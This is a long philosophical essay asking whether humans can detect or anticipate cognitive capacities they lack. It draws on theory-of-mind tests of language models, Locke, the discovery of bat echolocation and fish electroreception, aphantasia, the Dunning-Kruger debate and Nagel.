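# Can we anticipate cognitive capacities that humans do not have?

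## What is the argument that we recognise only the capacities we have?

A cognitive capacity is an ability to take in, represent or use information, such as remembering a face, planning a journey or working out what a friend believes. People who study the minds of animals, machines or hypothetical beings tend to start from what humans can do and check how much of it those minds can do too. This method would miss a capacity that no human has, because nobody would have written a test for it.

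The argument is that if humans lack a cognitive capacity, they could not notice it even in a being in front of them, and could not say in advance what it would be. Whether this conclusion follows is a question in the philosophy of mind. John Locke discussed a version of it in 1689, and research on large language models has raised it again. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word of a text and turn out to be able to do much else.

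### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

That research centres on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The name is a little misleading, since people can use this ability without being able to state a theory. They use it, for example, when they see a woman stop in the street, pat her pockets and turn back, and conclude that she thinks she left her keys at home. *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) notes that children usually acquire theory of mind at around four or five. Great apes seem to have much less of it than humans do.

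The ability to attribute beliefs to other people is hard to test for, because most everyday beliefs are true. If Sam correctly believes that a bag contains popcorn, a child can predict what Sam will say about the bag by looking into it, without considering what Sam believes. A prediction based on the bag's contents differs from one based on Sam's belief only when Sam is wrong. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner therefore introduced the false-belief task in 1983, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. In one common form, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. In another, the "Smarties task", a sweet box turns out to hold pencils, and the child has to say what somebody who has not looked inside will expect to find.

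Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford University, gave eleven language models tasks of both forms in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (PNAS, 2024). The details are in the preprint of the same title, Kosinski (2023). Because the classic stories were probably in the models' training text, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones.

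One of them concerns a bag that contains only popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to complete two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of. The right word is "popcorn", and the sentence only checks comprehension of the story. In the other, Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag of something. The right word is "chocolate", because that is what Sam believes the bag contains.

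A model could get the phone call right without understanding Sam's beliefs, by copying the label or by treating characters in such stories as always mistaken. So Kosinski added three controls to each task, each repeating the story with one small change so that Sam's belief is true.

| Version of the story | What changes | Word for the contents | Word for the phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Nothing | popcorn | chocolate |
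| Open container | Sam looks inside before she reads the label | popcorn | popcorn |
| Correct label | The label reads "popcorn" | popcorn | popcorn |
| Informed protagonist | A cousin phones to tell Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | popcorn | popcorn |

He then swapped popcorn and chocolate throughout and ran all four versions again. This made eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it completed all sixteen correctly. A model that guessed between the two words would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. One that copied the label would fail when Sam looks into the bag, and one that assumed she is always wrong would fail every control.

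The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the forty tasks. It solved 90% of those with a misleading container and 60% of those in which something moves. Two slightly older models, GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, solved 20%, and the oldest and smallest models solved none. Based on a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children, 75% is about the level of six-year-olds, but the comparison is loose because Kosinski scored the models more strictly than psychologists usually score children.

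He also gave ChatGPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, which mentions only a bag filled with popcorn, the model completed Sam's phone call with "popcorn" in nearly 99% of 1,000 runs. Once the story had mentioned the false label and made clear that Sam would not look inside, the answer changed to "chocolate". In the control where Sam does look inside, the model still wrote "chocolate" 11.5% of the time.

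Kosinski posted the first version of his paper in February 2023 and revised it six times by November 2024. Over those revisions, GPT-3-davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when he repaired the stories, and then to 20% when he added true-belief controls. ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%. His original claim, that theory of mind may have emerged in the models of late 2022, therefore did badly under his own improved test, leaving only a claim about GPT-4. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still repeats the old numbers, crediting GPT-3.5 with 93% and the level of a nine-year-old.

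### The Clever Hans objection

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that he was reacting to tiny movements of the people around him. Critics suspect that language models similarly reach the right answers without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University suggested, in Gilson's account, that GPT might have memorised answers from articles about the tests. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should remove the false belief, for instance by making the bag transparent so that Sam can see the popcorn whatever the label says. GPT-3-davinci-003 still answered as if she believed the label.

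Kosinski replied to both. He argued that a memorised ending would not help with new stories whose controls and reversals demand different answers, and that a superficial cue that works for the false-belief version should fail in the controls. He was more critical of Ullman, who had altered two of the forty tasks and written eight scenarios, which Kosinski considered too few to estimate how often the model fails. He added that no number of failures can prove that a capacity is absent, and that a failure may have an unrelated cause. Poor children, for example, may miss an item on an intelligence test because they have never heard of a regatta, and the model may have failed because it did not understand transparency. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives that last point some support, since systems that learn about the world only through language have never seen a transparent bag.

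The point about transparency is fair. The complaint about sample size seems weaker, because Ullman did not need to estimate the failure rate. A transparent bag makes the problem easier for anyone keeping track of what Sam can see, so a model's failure on that version is a reason to doubt that it was keeping track of Sam at all. Kosinski's own controls later confirmed this doubt for the model Ullman had tested, but not for GPT-4. However, a model with a rich enough set of learned associations about open bags, accurate labels and helpful cousins would pass the controls too. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS. Researchers who test animals have spent decades ruling out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, and combining several kinds of evidence, and Pang and colleagues want the same for language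 models.

Even perfect scores would not settle the older dispute over whether a computer that gives the right answers understands them. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers Chinese messages by following instructions. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand either. Kosinski thinks that the comparison suits single neurons better than networks. He argues that if every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain were replaced with a tiny room of this sort, the whole brain would still understand Chinese, though no operator in it did. He leaves the reader to decide at what point between one such room and a complete brain theory of mind appears.

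Research since then has not settled the matter. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers, which mostly study false beliefs and GPT models. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did well on false beliefs but poorly at spotting a faux pas, where a speaker gives offence without realising it. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Kosinski's results led him to conclude, controversially, that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tasks do not measure it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, are closer to the second view. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour,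 which the usual benchmarks do not test for. When they tested for it themselves, they concluded that GPT-4o lacks its core features. The 2026 survey that repeats the old GPT-3.5 score also warns that structured tasks may overstate how robust the models' social reasoning is.

All of these results concern models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about what the systems of 2026 can do. But they do show that having a capacity does little to help people agree on whether something else has it. Everyone in this dispute has theory of mind and the concept of it, yet they cannot agree whether GPT-4 has it. James Strachan told IEEE Spectrum that tests on humans assume that a person has theory of mind and measure only how much; nobody knows how to test whether it is there at all, in the sense of an inner quality.

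### From the experiments to an argument

In the preprint, Kosinski expects future models to do better than humans at inferring mental states, which humans can already do. He went further in an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, asking how people could control systems with "abilities we might not even begin to comprehend". The argument below is a reconstruction of what that remark can be read as suggesting, not Kosinski's own argument. It holds that we recognised theory of mind in a machine because we have it ourselves, so we would miss a capacity we lack. Neither the preprint nor the interview contains this reasoning, and Kosinski told Dolan almost the opposite, that psychology is "uniquely positioned to detect and explore" non-human psychological processes.

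1. To recognise a capacity, a being needs a concept of that capacity.
2. A being can get the concept of a mental capacity only by having the capacity.
3. There are possible mental capacities that humans lack.
4. Therefore humans can neither recognise those capacities nor anticipate them.

Steps 1 and 2 together form what we can call the possession premise, that only a being that has a mental capacity can recognise it. On this premise, having the capacity is necessary for recognising it but need not be sufficient. Behaviourist psychologists, for example, had theory of mind but for decades refused to discuss mental states in animals. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes this prohibition as now widely seen as too restrictive.

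The conclusion's claim about recognition follows from the premises. Its claim about anticipation does not quite follow, because steps 1 to 3 do not mention anticipation. It needs a further assumption, that nobody can predict the arrival of something for which they have no concept. People without a concept of some capacity plainly cannot predict it under its proper name, but they might still predict that something with a certain effect will arrive, so the assumption is doubtful if it rules that out too.

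The premise is more plausible than it sounds in the abstract. Suppose that the people who marked ChatGPT-4's answers had no theory of mind. They would reason roughly like young children who fail the Smarties task, who say that someone who has never opened the box will expect pencils because it holds pencils. Their answer key for the popcorn story would give "popcorn" for both the contents and the phone call. When ChatGPT-4 answered "chocolate", they would mistake this evidence of a capacity for an error, and they would give a higher score to a model that could not infer Sam's beliefs.

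### Locke on missing senses

Step 2 has a precedent in Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). In Book II, chapter ii, Locke argues that the mind cannot make a simple idea for itself, and he invites anyone who disagrees to imagine a taste they have never experienced. He adds that if humans had only four senses, they could no more conceive of the qualities the fifth reveals than we can conceive of the objects of a sixth, seventh or eighth. The chapter is about qualities of bodies, such as colours and smells. But the previous chapter says that our ideas of mental operations, such as believing and doubting, come from observing our own minds at work. If that is right, the point also applies to capacities.

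How widely the argument applies is less clear. Locke restricts it to *simple* ideas, and thinks the mind can combine these into complex ideas of things it has never encountered. So its scope depends largely on whether the idea of an unfamiliar capacity is simple, like the taste of pineapple, or something a person could assemble from parts. Theory of mind is a hard case. It can be defined in a sentence, but the definition uses the word "belief", and a being without theory of mind presumably lacks that idea too. Other capacities might be definable using only familiar ideas.

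Locke also stops short of the argument's conclusion. He thinks it would be presumptuous to deny that creatures elsewhere in the universe have senses that we lack, but he insists that nobody can conceive what those senses would reveal. He sees no conflict between these two views, and there is none if we distinguish the several things that "recognise" can mean.

### Four things that "recognise" can mean

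*Detection* is establishing from behaviour or results that a being can do something, whether or not we know how it does it. *Description* is saying what the capacity is in terms that the describer understands. *Imagination* here means forming an idea of what it would be like to have and use the capacity. *Anticipation* is saying that a capacity will or could arise, and what it would do, before anyone has observed it.

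We could give the examiners without theory of mind a different test, based on another of Kosinski's stories. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes home wanting to play with it. Suppose this happened twenty times with real people, and the examiners and ChatGPT-4 each predicted where the person coming home would look. The examiners would choose the box every time, because that is where the cat is. ChatGPT-4 would choose the basket, and that is where people would go. After twenty rounds, the examiners would have to see that the machine can foresee something they cannot.

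The examiners therefore detect the ability without having, or needing, a concept of what the machine is doing, so step 1 is false if "recognise" means "detect". They cannot imagine the ability, as the argument predicts, because they have no idea what it is to see a person as mistaken. With patience they might partly describe it with a rule such as "people go to the place where they last saw the thing", which uses only the concepts of place and seeing. That rule would work for the cat but not for a false label or a lying cousin. Before the first round they would have had no reason to expect this particular ability, but they might have noticed that people often walk to empty baskets and suspected that a better predictor than themselves was possible.

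The two tests differed in where the right answers came from. The examiners wrote the key to the written exam, so it contained their blind spot. In the test with the cat, the answer came from where people walked, which does not depend on anyone's concepts. The possession premise looks strong when the observer has to decide what counts as success, but weak when facts about the world settle it.

A capacity may differ from ours in degree, as more of something humans have, or in kind, as something with no human counterpart. The argument is only about differences in kind. The experiments on language models so far bear on differences in degree, even where the models do better than people. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 beat adults on chains of six nested mental states, but adults can follow such chains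 too, with more mistakes. Whether a capacity differs in degree or in kind can also depend on how one describes it, and a score would look the same either way. The machine in the cat test predicts people's movements better than the examiners do, which is a difference in degree if we judge only by results. But if it does so by tracking beliefs, its method depends on a capacity for which the examiners have no counterpart, which is a difference in kind.

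## Must an observer have a capacity to detect it in others?

Real people have been in a position similar to that of the imaginary examiners who have no theory of mind and must guess where people will look for a cat. They have watched an animal or another person do something that they themselves could not do or explain. If only a being that has a capacity can detect it, these observers should have noticed nothing. The best-documented case is echolocation, bats' ability to find objects by the echoes of their own calls.

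### How people discovered echolocation

In 1793 the Italian physiologist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that a captive owl crashed into the walls when his candle went out. He tried the same thing with bats, which had no trouble in the dark. History of Information's *Lazaro Spallanzani Discovers Echolocation or Biosonar* quotes the story from a 1958 book by Donald Griffin, a zoologist who helped to explain how bats do this.

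The natural explanation was that bats can see in light too faint for owls. Spallanzani put hoods on them and they stopped flying, which seemed to confirm it. But a hood of very light texture had the same effect, so he concluded that the hood itself was hampering them. According to *Vespertilio*, an early encyclopaedia article, he next gummed the bats' eyes shut, then covered them with leather, and finally destroyed them. The bats flew as well as before, which ruled out sight. Some even came back from a night's hunting full of insects, according to the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar*.

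To rule out touch, Spallanzani coated bats with varnish and flour paste, and they still flew skilfully. The Dutch zoologist Dijkgraaf recounts in *Die Sinneswelt der Fledermäuse* that Spallanzani also blocked hearing, smell and taste in turn, and that this didn't seem to affect their flight either. In 1794 Spallanzani therefore suggested that bats might have a sense unknown in humans.

His result for hearing was wrong. In *Experiments on bats deprived of sight*, Jurine describes hanging willow twigs six inches apart in a room in Geneva and watching blinded bats fly between them without touching one. When he filled a bat's ears with wax and turpentine, it flew very badly. A bat with blocked ears and no eyes rushed head first at the ceiling and hit the twigs with its wings. Jurine concluded that hearing seems to take the place of sight.

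Spallanzani wondered whether the plugs simply distressed the animals, and he designed a control that would still look good today. He fitted bats with ear plugs that had tiny brass tubes running through them. Bats with open tubes flew normally, while bats with wax in the tubes lost their way. Both groups had something uncomfortable in their ears, so discomfort could not explain the difference. (Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 14.1*, from a physiology textbook, has Spallanzani discovering the role of the ears before Jurine. Dijkgraaf, who had studied Spallanzani's own notes, puts Jurine first.)

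The two men now knew that bats needed their ears, but not what the bats were listening to. Apart from the flutter of their wings, bats seemed silent. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier dismissed the idea of a sixth sense in 1795 and proposed that bats feel the air pile up against their wings as they approach an obstacle. He had done no experiments, and the varnished bats were already evidence against his theory, but it stayed in textbooks for more than a century.

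Walter Hahn at Indiana University took up the question again in 1908, without having heard of Jurine. He divided a room with vertical wires and counted how often bats touched them. The count rose considerably only when he blocked their ears. *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills*, a history by a former member of Griffin's laboratory, records two further guesses. After the Titanic sank in 1912, the inventor Hiram Maxim proposed that ships could find icebergs with low-pitched sound, much as he thought bats found obstacles with the sound of their wingbeats. In 1920 the physiologist Hamilton Hartridge pointed out that low frequencies would hardly reflect from obstacles as small as the ones bats avoid, and suggested that bats used sounds too high for humans to hear. The history treats Hartridge's suggestion as the birth of the concept of echolocation, eighteen years before anyone detected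 such a sound from a bat.

George Pierce, a Harvard physicist, was the first person with a suitable instrument. He had built a detector for high-pitched sounds and was using it on insects. Griffin, then an undergraduate, brought him some bats, and the detector clicked and rattled whenever they were active, but it rarely picked up anything from bats in flight. In 1938 Pierce and Griffin therefore claimed only that bats produce ultrasound (sound above the human limit of about 20 kHz) and suggested that the calls might be social. Griffin (1998) explains the mistake in his autobiography, *Donald R. Griffin*. Both the calls and the detector were directional, and he and Pierce had not aimed the detector straight at an approaching bat.

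Griffin then worked with Robert Galambos, a fellow student who was recording electrical responses from the inner ear. Galambos found responses in bats at frequencies up to 98 kHz, which showed that bats could hear their own calls. They then hung a row of wires across a room and counted how often bats hit them. Galambos recalls in *Donald R. Griffin* (Gross, 2005), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that they tested each bat when it was normal, deaf or mute. Blindfolds made no difference, but plugged ears left the bats disoriented. Injury could not explain these results, because all the impairments were reversible.

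Griffin and Galambos's new test was to silence the bats by tying their mouths shut and sealing them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. The bats could still hear, and their wings made as much noise as ever, but they could not find their way until a tiny crack opened in the seal. This ruled out Maxim's theory that bats rely on the sound of their wingbeats, along with any theory that they merely listen to the sounds around them, and showed that a bat had to call and hear the echoes.

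Many colleagues did not believe at first that bats navigate by echolocation. Radar and sonar were still military secrets, and Griffin recalled that the comparison with bats struck most people as "not only implausible but emotionally repugnant". Visits to the laboratory and a film of the experiments convinced them.

Meanwhile Dijkgraaf, cut off in the occupied Netherlands, reached almost the same conclusion without a detector. In a quiet room at night he could just hear his bats ticking, like somebody winding a lady's wristwatch, and the ticking sped up when they approached an obstacle. He fitted the bats with paper muzzles with a hinged lid. They flew elegantly with the lid open and bumped into things with it closed. He also tested Cuvier's theory, which nobody had done before, by cutting the nerves to some bats' wings, and this made no difference to their flying.

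### Did the discoverers really lack the capacity?

Spallanzani detected an unexplained ability in bats almost at once, but it took another century and a half to describe it correctly. *Box Extension 14.1* attributes the delay partly to the period's ignorance of ultrasound, which seems right, and partly to people not generally understanding that animals might have senses humans lack. The second explanation seems weaker, because Spallanzani proposed exactly such a sense. The title of his published letters of 1794 refers to the suspicion of a new sense in bats, and Cuvier understood the proposal well enough to reject it. Hartridge had conceived of echolocation in 1920, although Gross calls it "previously inconceivable".

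A defender of the possession premise can reply that bat echolocation is too easy a case. Humans can hear and know what an echo is, so they lacked only the upper part of the frequency range. Some humans even echolocate. In 1749 the philosopher Denis Diderot described a blind acquaintance who could sense objects and judge their distance, and he thought the man felt the air on his face. By the 1940s there were fourteen theories of this "facial vision", including magnetism and vestigial organs in the skin. So perhaps people could recognise echolocation in bats only because they had a little of it themselves.

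The history of facial vision makes this hard to believe. In 1944, Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach of Cornell University published experiments (reprinted in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Research Bulletin*, 1966) in which blindfolded people walked towards a wall or a board and raised an arm when they sensed it. Two of the four participants, Supa and another man, were blind and used the ability every day, yet neither could say how he did it. Supa thought that hearing helped, while the other man thought that sounds got in his way. Psychologists had to work it out by removing one source of information after another, much as Griffin and Galambos did with bats.

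The electric sense of fish is a clearer case, because humans have nothing like it. Charles Darwin was puzzled that some fish have organs whose electric discharges are far too weak to stun anything. Griffin (1978), in *The Sensory Physiology of Animal Orientation*, explains how Hans Lissmann solved the problem in 1958. The fish produce an electric field and sense how nearby objects distort it, which lets them find their way in muddy water. Later researchers found that sharks, which have no such organs, can locate a smaller fish buried in mud by the voltages its body produces. When the researchers replaced the buried fish with electrodes giving off similar voltages, hungry sharks attacked the electrodes. There was no fish to see or smell, so only the electric field could have drawn them.

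Researchers made these discoveries without feeling an electric field. They knew about electricity from instruments and physical theory, and they could see where the shark bit. We know that a shark's electric sense reveals buried fish, so Locke was wrong in one way to think that we could not conceive what a sixth sense would reveal. He may still be right that we cannot imagine how the fish seems to the shark.

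### People who lack what other people have

Within a single species, the observer and the observed can at least talk to each other, but this does not always help as much as one would expect. At twenty-six, the chemist John Dalton was still not convinced that his colour vision was unusual. In *Extraordinary Facts Relating to the Vision of Colours*, which he read to a Manchester society in 1794, he describes looking at a pink geranium by candlelight. It had looked sky-blue to him by day, and now it looked red. Astonished, he asked his friends about the change, but they all said that the colour was much the same in both lights, and only his brother saw the change as he did.

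By comparing reports, Dalton had detected that other people could make a distinction he could not. He wrongly attributed his inability to blue-tinted fluid in his eyes, and left instructions for a doctor to examine them after his death. The doctor found the fluid clear. In 1995, David Hunt and colleagues extracted DNA from a preserved piece of one eye and concluded that Dalton had lacked the pigment most sensitive to the middle of the spectrum.

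Differences in mental imagery took longer to come to light. In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Francis Galton reports asking a hundred men to picture their breakfast table and say how clearly they saw it. Many of the scientists he first approached told him that they had no such images and thought him fanciful for taking the phrase "mental imagery" literally. Galton compared them to a colour-blind man who has not discovered his defect. William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins reanalysed the survey in 2006 and found that his figures do not support his claim that scientists are poor at imagery. But some people do report having no mental images, and in 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described twenty-one of them and named the condition aphantasia.

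These cases give the possession premise some support. People without imagery had heard others speak of "the mind's eye" all their lives and had taken it for a figure of speech. They had little reason in ordinary life to think otherwise, because a person can usually answer questions about a breakfast table by remembering facts about it. Galton's method also could not settle whether two people who described their images differently actually had different imagery. Someone might have images and fail to notice them, or might use words more cautiously.

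More recent tests don't rely on descriptions alone. One uses binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye sees a different pattern, such as red horizontal stripes in one and green vertical stripes in the other. Most people see one pattern at a time instead of a blend, and imagining one beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson compared fifteen people with aphantasia to 209 people from the general population. Imagining a pattern had almost no effect on what the people with aphantasia saw.

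Pupils provide another test, since they shrink in bright light and, for most people, also shrink slightly when they imagine something bright. Lachlan Kay and colleagues reported in 2022 that imagining bright shapes had this effect in a group of forty-two people, but they found no evidence of it in eighteen people with aphantasia. The eighteen people's pupils reacted normally to real shapes. Their pupils also widened when they tried to imagine four shapes instead of one, which suggests they were making an effort, because pupils widen when a task is harder.

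The samples are small and the participants identified themselves as having aphantasia, so the results are better evidence of a difference between groups than a basis for diagnosing an individual. They also leave open whether the participants form no images or form images that are unconscious and too weak to affect their eyes. But a researcher with aphantasia could run both tests and interpret the results as well as anyone, because the tests only require recording which stripes a participant saw or how wide their pupils were.

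### The chimpanzee who remembered numerals

Observers can also see a superior capacity where there is none. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University, describes a possible superior capacity in a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the memory test, five numerals appeared at random places and then turned into white squares, which he had to touch in the order of the numbers they had replaced. When the numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of the trials right. When the numerals vanished after about a fifth of a second, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80% right, while the students fell to about 40%.

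Many people took this to show that a chimpanzee had a kind of memory humans lack. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice and reported in 2009 that they did as well as Ayumu at the shortest exposure. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students and came to a similar conclusion in 2010.

Four people matched Ayumu's score after practice, which shows that humans can reach it but not how many could. We also cannot tell from these studies whether Ayumu uses the same method. He may keep something like a snapshot of the screen while humans learn to take in the numerals as a group, and both methods could produce a score of 80%. Still, the studies remove the reason for thinking that his score was out of human reach. The original comparison was a fair way to find a difference in performance, but it did not control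 for practice.

### How to find a capacity one does not have

In all these cases, the observers needed a result they could judge without the capacity in question. A person can see whether a bat hits a wire or a shark bites an electrode, and Dalton could hear what his friends called the geranium. Such a result shows that an animal or a person is getting information. Identifying the source requires controls, and most of the effort went into these. Spallanzani's brass tubes distinguished the effects of deafness from those of discomfort, and the electrodes distinguished the effect of an electric field from that of the smell of a fish. Without such a control, observers believed that the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic.

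Instruments often help by making imperceptible things perceptible to humans, as Pierce's detector did by turning ultrasound into rattling. The same approach works on machines. In 2018, Google researchers reported that a neural network could tell men's retinas from women's in photographs, which eye doctors could not do. The researchers checked its answers against the patients' records. The watch-like ticking that Dijkgraaf heard shows that an instrument is not always essential, but he was lucky that the ticking was just loud enough to hear.

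The method does require concepts. Griffin and Galambos could not have explained the sealed-mouth test without the idea of an echo, and Lissmann needed the idea of an electric field. But they put together their descriptions from physics and the animals' behavior, without having the capacities they were studying. According to step 2 of the argument, a being can get the concept of a mental capacity only by having that capacity. This is false for sensing electric fields, at least if the concept need only be good enough to explain what the capacity is for and how it works. It might still be true for capacities that are hard to describe in familiar terms.

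### Do poor performers fail to recognise skill?

The most popular evidence that an observer does need the capacity comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning of Cornell University. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), they argue that doing some tasks well takes the same knowledge as telling whether anyone has done them well. Somebody with a poor grasp of grammar will write bad sentences and also fail to see what is wrong with them. Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how they compared with others. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than only 12% of participants but thought they had done better than 62%.

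In one of their experiments, they invited the best and worst performers on the grammar test back some weeks later to mark a sample of other students' papers. The worst performers marked less accurately, and seeing better answers than their own did not lead them to lower their opinion of themselves. The best performers realised that they had overestimated everyone else and raised their opinion of themselves. The worst performers look like a real version of the examiners who write a wrong answer key and mark ChatGPT-4 down for being right.

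The size of the effect is in doubt for a statistical reason. If everyone has only a vague idea of their own ability and guesses that they are somewhat above average, people at the bottom will greatly overestimate themselves and people at the top will underestimate themselves, even if both groups have equally little insight. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day, and their guesses will look too high even if they are right about their usual ability.

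Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski therefore tested a prediction that this explanation does not make. If less able people really have less insight, their estimates of themselves should be more scattered around the general trend than other people's. In a 2020 study of 929 people who took an intelligence test, they found no such difference and concluded that the effect is mostly an artefact. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with thousands of participants. They reported in 2021 that a model fitted the data better if it assumed that poor performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. So the effect may be real but smaller than the famous figures suggest.

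Even at full size, the effect would support the premise only where observers have to supply the right answers themselves. With an answer key, the markers in the grammar experiment could have counted the correct answers. Kruger and Dunning's participants also differed only in degree. They all knew some grammar, and in a further experiment a short lesson in logic made poor performers better judges of their own work. Extending these findings to a capacity that nobody can learn is a large step.

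Some subjects have no test of success that is independent of our own judgement. If a being were much better than humans at judging which poems are good, for example, we would have to assess its judgements with our own taste. Checking whether it predicted what readers would like would test a different skill. In such cases, the premise that an observer must have a capacity to detect it in others is still somewhat plausible.

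### What detection leaves out

A detected capacity may remain undescribed for a long time. Spallanzani wrote that bats were using a new sense, but he knew almost nothing else about it. Even a good description may not convey the experience of having the capacity. A complete account of how bats use echoes might not answer Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. Dalton learned that other people saw something in the geranium that he did not, but he could not have come to see it by questioning them further.

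Detection also depends on someone thinking of a result to check for. For ten years after Griffin and Galambos proved echolocation, Griffin thought of it as a way for bats to avoid collisions. It seemed impossible that an insect could return an echo loud enough for a fast-moving bat to hear. In 1951 he recorded bats hunting outdoors and found that they called throughout the chase, with the same rapid buzzes they had made in the laboratory when dodging wires. He later wrote that "our scientific imaginations had simply failed to consider" that bats might use echolocation to hunt. Spallanzani had reported more than 150 years before these recordings that blinded bats could catch insects.

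In his lecture on animal orientation, Griffin blames "simplicity filters", the habit of considering only fairly simple explanations and neglecting whatever does not fit them. His example is hearing in fish, which many people still denied in the 1950s, decades after careful experiments had demonstrated it. Scientists were also slow to consider that insects might see the direction in which light is polarised, which human eyes barely register. Some echolocation, however, is audible to humans. Less than twenty years after Spallanzani's experiments, Alexander von Humboldt heard oilbirds clicking as they flew around a dark Venezuelan cave. *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* suggests that this clue could have solved the bat puzzle about 135 years sooner if the two men had corresponded.

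All of these capacities were detectable, but people overlooked them because they had no reason to look or because they dismissed the evidence. The argument's warning is therefore partly right, though for a reason unrelated to whether observers have the capacity themselves. A capacity that produces no odd results, or only results that observers dismiss as noise, can go unnoticed for centuries even if a simple test would reveal it.

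It is hard to say how often this happens, because the history of science records only the capacities that someone eventually found. Several of those discoveries began by accident, such as when a candle went out or someone saw a flower in unusual light. Griffin also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an animal can sense a form of energy because it could make good use of it. Similarly, an unexplained success may turn out to require only practice, as Ayumu's did.

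## Are there thoughts that no human could have?

Researchers could describe the electric sense of fish because physicists had already developed the concept of an electric field. They could not have described a capacity that required a concept no human could form. Several philosophers think such concepts exist. If they are right, no instrument or experiment would supply the missing concept, so some capacities may remain impossible to describe even though the possession premise is false in general. Their opponents reply that humans can understand anything that has an explanation, or that talk of thoughts beyond our reach makes no sense.

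### What it is like to be a bat

In 1973 and 1974, while visiting Rockefeller University in New York, the philosopher Thomas Nagel had long conversations with Griffin about bats and animal consciousness. Nagel's paper about bats came out in October 1974, and *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 2024) reprints it with a new preface.

Nagel accepts what biologists have found about echolocation, but doubts that any of it tells us how things seem to the bat. He tries to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic. As far as he can do this at all, it tells him what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. People draw on their own experience to imagine things, and he thinks that no adding, subtracting or combining of human experiences would produce the bat's. We can form at most a "schematic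 conception" of the bat's experience. We can say that bats perceive what lies ahead of them in three dimensions and feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, but not how any of this feels to them.

Nagel argues that a fact can exist even if we cannot conceive of it. He asks us to picture intelligent Martians who study humans and cannot work out what it is like to be one. If they concluded that there is nothing precise to work out, they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us. We would make the same mistake if we concluded this about bats.

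Nagel draws a much wider conclusion from this, that some facts lie beyond any concepts humans could have. He distinguishes these from facts that humans could grasp but might never have discovered. For example, transfinite numbers, which are infinite quantities of different sizes, would still have existed if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them in the nineteenth century. Nagel thinks that humans may never be able to grasp other facts, however long the species lasts, and that we can be compelled to admit they exist "without being able to state or comprehend them".

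The bat example supports only part of this. Griffin and his successors described echolocation, a capacity to take in and use information, in detail, but they could not convey the experience that goes with it. The example is therefore good evidence of a limit on imagining, but it leaves open whether there is any capacity, or any truth about the world outside experience, that humans could not describe.

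### People who could never learn relativity

Nagel came closer to such a case in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He points out that people who never pass a mental age of nine cannot understand general relativity, Maxwell's equations, or Gödel's theorem. Suppose there were a whole species like that. They could have a language that we could translate into part of ours, and we could correctly say that there are things about the world they cannot conceive.

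If the species of permanent nine-year-olds existed but we never had, relativity would still be true and still be beyond them, although nobody would be around to say so. Nagel then applies the same reasoning to us. Beings might exist who stand to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds, and they could truly say that some things are beyond us. What they would have said is still true if they do not exist. A truth therefore does not depend on anyone, including us, being able to think it.

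This shows that the idea of permanent limits makes sense and that nothing rules them out in advance, but not that we have any. The argument is weakest where it moves from the nine-year-olds to us. Other adults may have crossed a threshold that the nine-year-olds have not, beyond which a mind can learn anything given enough time. In that case, no one could have thoughts that are permanently beyond us, as some of ours are beyond the nine-year-olds.

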